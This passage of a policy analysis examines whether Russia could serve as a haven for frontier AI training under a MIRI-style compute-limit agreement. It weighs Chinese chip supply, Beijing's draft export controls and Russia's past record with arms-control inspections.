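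Any large site would also be exposed to attack. Russia's nuclear weapons make an open American strike very unlikely, but they have not stopped Ukraine, whose drones have hit refineries deep inside Russia and, in June 2025, bombers at several air bases. Kiselev describes petrol shortages and energy companies paying for their own air defences. If Ukraine joined MIRI's agreement, it could attack a Russian data centre as a Protective Action and claim the agreement's support. Washington could also use covert sabotage. A small site in an ordinary building would be safer and could still break a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

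Russia's dependence on China may be its largest drawback as a host. In the first weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, Darrell West of Brookings said that the Russians "have nowhere to go, and the Chinese know that" (Vanian 2022, *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia’s A.I. ambitions*). Russian reliance on Chinese imports and models has grown since then. A developer that moved to Russia to escape a US–China agreement would still depend on China for replacement chips.

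### Whether China would refuse to supply Russia

China already sells Russia some chips, although the argument that Russia would make a poor haven assumes that China would withhold them. VTB, another state-controlled bank, began installing Chinese GPUs in March 2026, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*. A bank executive said they worked reliably for speech recognition, text analysis and generative models. An engineer familiar with Russian supercomputers told the same outlet that creating new models on such chips is much harder than running existing ones.

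In May Gref said he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, Sber's main AI model, Reuters reported. Sber would have to compete with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which are already trying to buy more of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips than Huawei can easily make. Huawei has probably sold few AI chips to Russia so far. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it has seen no evidence of significant sales abroad.

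A shortage of chips and fear of American sanctions now hold Chinese companies back from supplying Russia, rather than any decision by Beijing to keep AI from the country. The Russia Program cites fear of sanctions as the reason Chinese factories won't manufacture Russian processors. A training ban could ease the shortage, because Chinese companies would need fewer training chips at home. Huawei might then have spare chips just as Russian demand rose, unless the agreement also capped production.

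China's commerce ministry proposed new export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would restrict 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

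The draft would give Beijing better records and a legal basis for refusing some exports. It is weaker evidence that China would refuse Russia. A list of technologies doesn't necessarily cover finished chips, and the draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers. T-Bank could keep using the versions of Qwen it has already downloaded.

The lower the training limit, the more strictly China would have to control chip exports to Russia. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. If 1 percent of them, or 7,500 chips, reached Russia and each was worth half an H100 for training, together they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about six days. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months would take about 52,000 chips, or 7 percent of the year's planned production. Beijing would almost certainly notice a sale that large, but 7,500 chips might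 reach Russia through middlemen without its approval.

China's treatment of North Korea is a rough precedent for how it might treat Russia. China voted for each round of UN nuclear sanctions between 2006 and 2017, but UN experts repeatedly found banned coal and fuel moving between the two countries. China did not want North Korea to have the bomb, but it cared more about keeping its neighbour's government from collapsing. Russia is a more valuable partner, so China might again support the rule but enforce it loosely.

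There are good reasons to expect China to make more effort over AI chips. If it had agreed to stop its own frontier training, a Russian project would threaten its security and defeat the purpose of stopping. The United States would also watch Chinese exports closely and could leave the agreement if it found large sales. As long as China wanted the agreement to last, it would probably refuse Russia enough chips to match today's frontier. It would be much less likely to stop Russia from getting the few thousand chips that could break MIRI's limit. This is a judgement about incentives, since no Chinese government has yet faced the choice.

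A Chinese government that wanted to cheat might run its banned training in Russia. Chips moved to Siberia would be out of reach of American inspectors in China and protected by Russian nuclear weapons. But China would have to trust Russia with the hardware and the model, which makes a hidden site at home more attractive. Still, inspectors would need to check where Chinese chips go as well as where they are made.

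### Joining for status or sanctions relief

Russia might do better by signing an agreement like MIRI's draft. Membership could give it legal access to advanced AI chips for the first time since 2022, and in exchange it would give up frontier training that it can barely do now. In terms of computing power alone, this is a better offer than the Emirates would get, because they can already buy the chips.

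The United States and Europe would have to relax sanctions they imposed on Russia for invading Ukraine, and Ukraine would object to Russia receiving advanced chips. The coalition could keep the Russian military from using the chips only if inspectors had continuous access. Russia plans to use AI throughout its armed forces, including its strategic nuclear forces, according to Sokolov's account of the state armaments programme for 2027–2036. Russia would almost certainly ask for closed military sites, as India might.

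Russia would also care about its status. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, compared countries with their own large language models to a new "nuclear club", ThePrint reported. Putin has called Russia one of only three countries able to develop home-grown AI for sensitive government and defence work, according to Euronext. MIRI's draft would deny Russia equal standing with the United States and China, the only countries guaranteed seats on its Executive Council. Russia would probably demand a guaranteed seat too, but the United States might refuse, fearing that Russia would usually vote with China.

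Russia's stated positions suggest that it prefers international AI bodies to binding limits. In May 2026 Putin and Xi signed a declaration backing China's proposal for a global AI governance body, and Russia had already supported the New Delhi summit declaration. Neither text would cap Russian training. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution that called for more talks on autonomous weapons but went no further, and which 166 states supported.

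The early record of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, is more encouraging. It came into force in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, and together they carried out more than 300. Russia let American officers visit missile and bomber bases that were far more sensitive than most data centres. The treaty gave the two countries equal rights, which MIRI's draft would not do.

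Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia blocked their return in August 2022, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits, but American inspectors could no longer check. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the limits for a further year, again without inspections. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

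Pauses in nuclear weapons inspections were tolerable because neither side could gain a decisive advantage quickly, and satellites could still watch missile silos. Russia could exceed MIRI's limit in less than three days with 9,700 H100s in one place. If a dispute over Ukraine kept inspectors out for eight months, the same chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Russia's behaviour under the Chemical Weapons Convention is a worse sign. In 2017 international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. A few months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with the nerve agent Novichok. Britain and its allies blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. If they were right, Russia had kept a small secret programme while inspectors watched the declared one. Russia would find it easier to explain a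 few racks of unregistered GPUs than a nerve agent.

In March 2024, Russia also used its Security Council veto to end the UN expert panel that reported on sanctions against North Korea, which had begun supplying Russia with shells for the war in Ukraine. If a treaty relied on the Security Council to renew its inspectors' mandate, Russia could veto that renewal too.

Such a record doesn't make a deal worthless, but it affects what Russia should receive first. If the coalition delivered 50,000 chips at the start, Russia could suspend inspections and keep the chips. It would be safer to give Russian companies and scientists remote access to monitored chips in another country, because the coalition could end that access as soon as Russia stopped cooperating. Moscow would dislike giving the coalition that control. Putin has said that Russia cannot allow "critical dependence on foreign systems",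 and he would probably insist on hardware on Russian soil.
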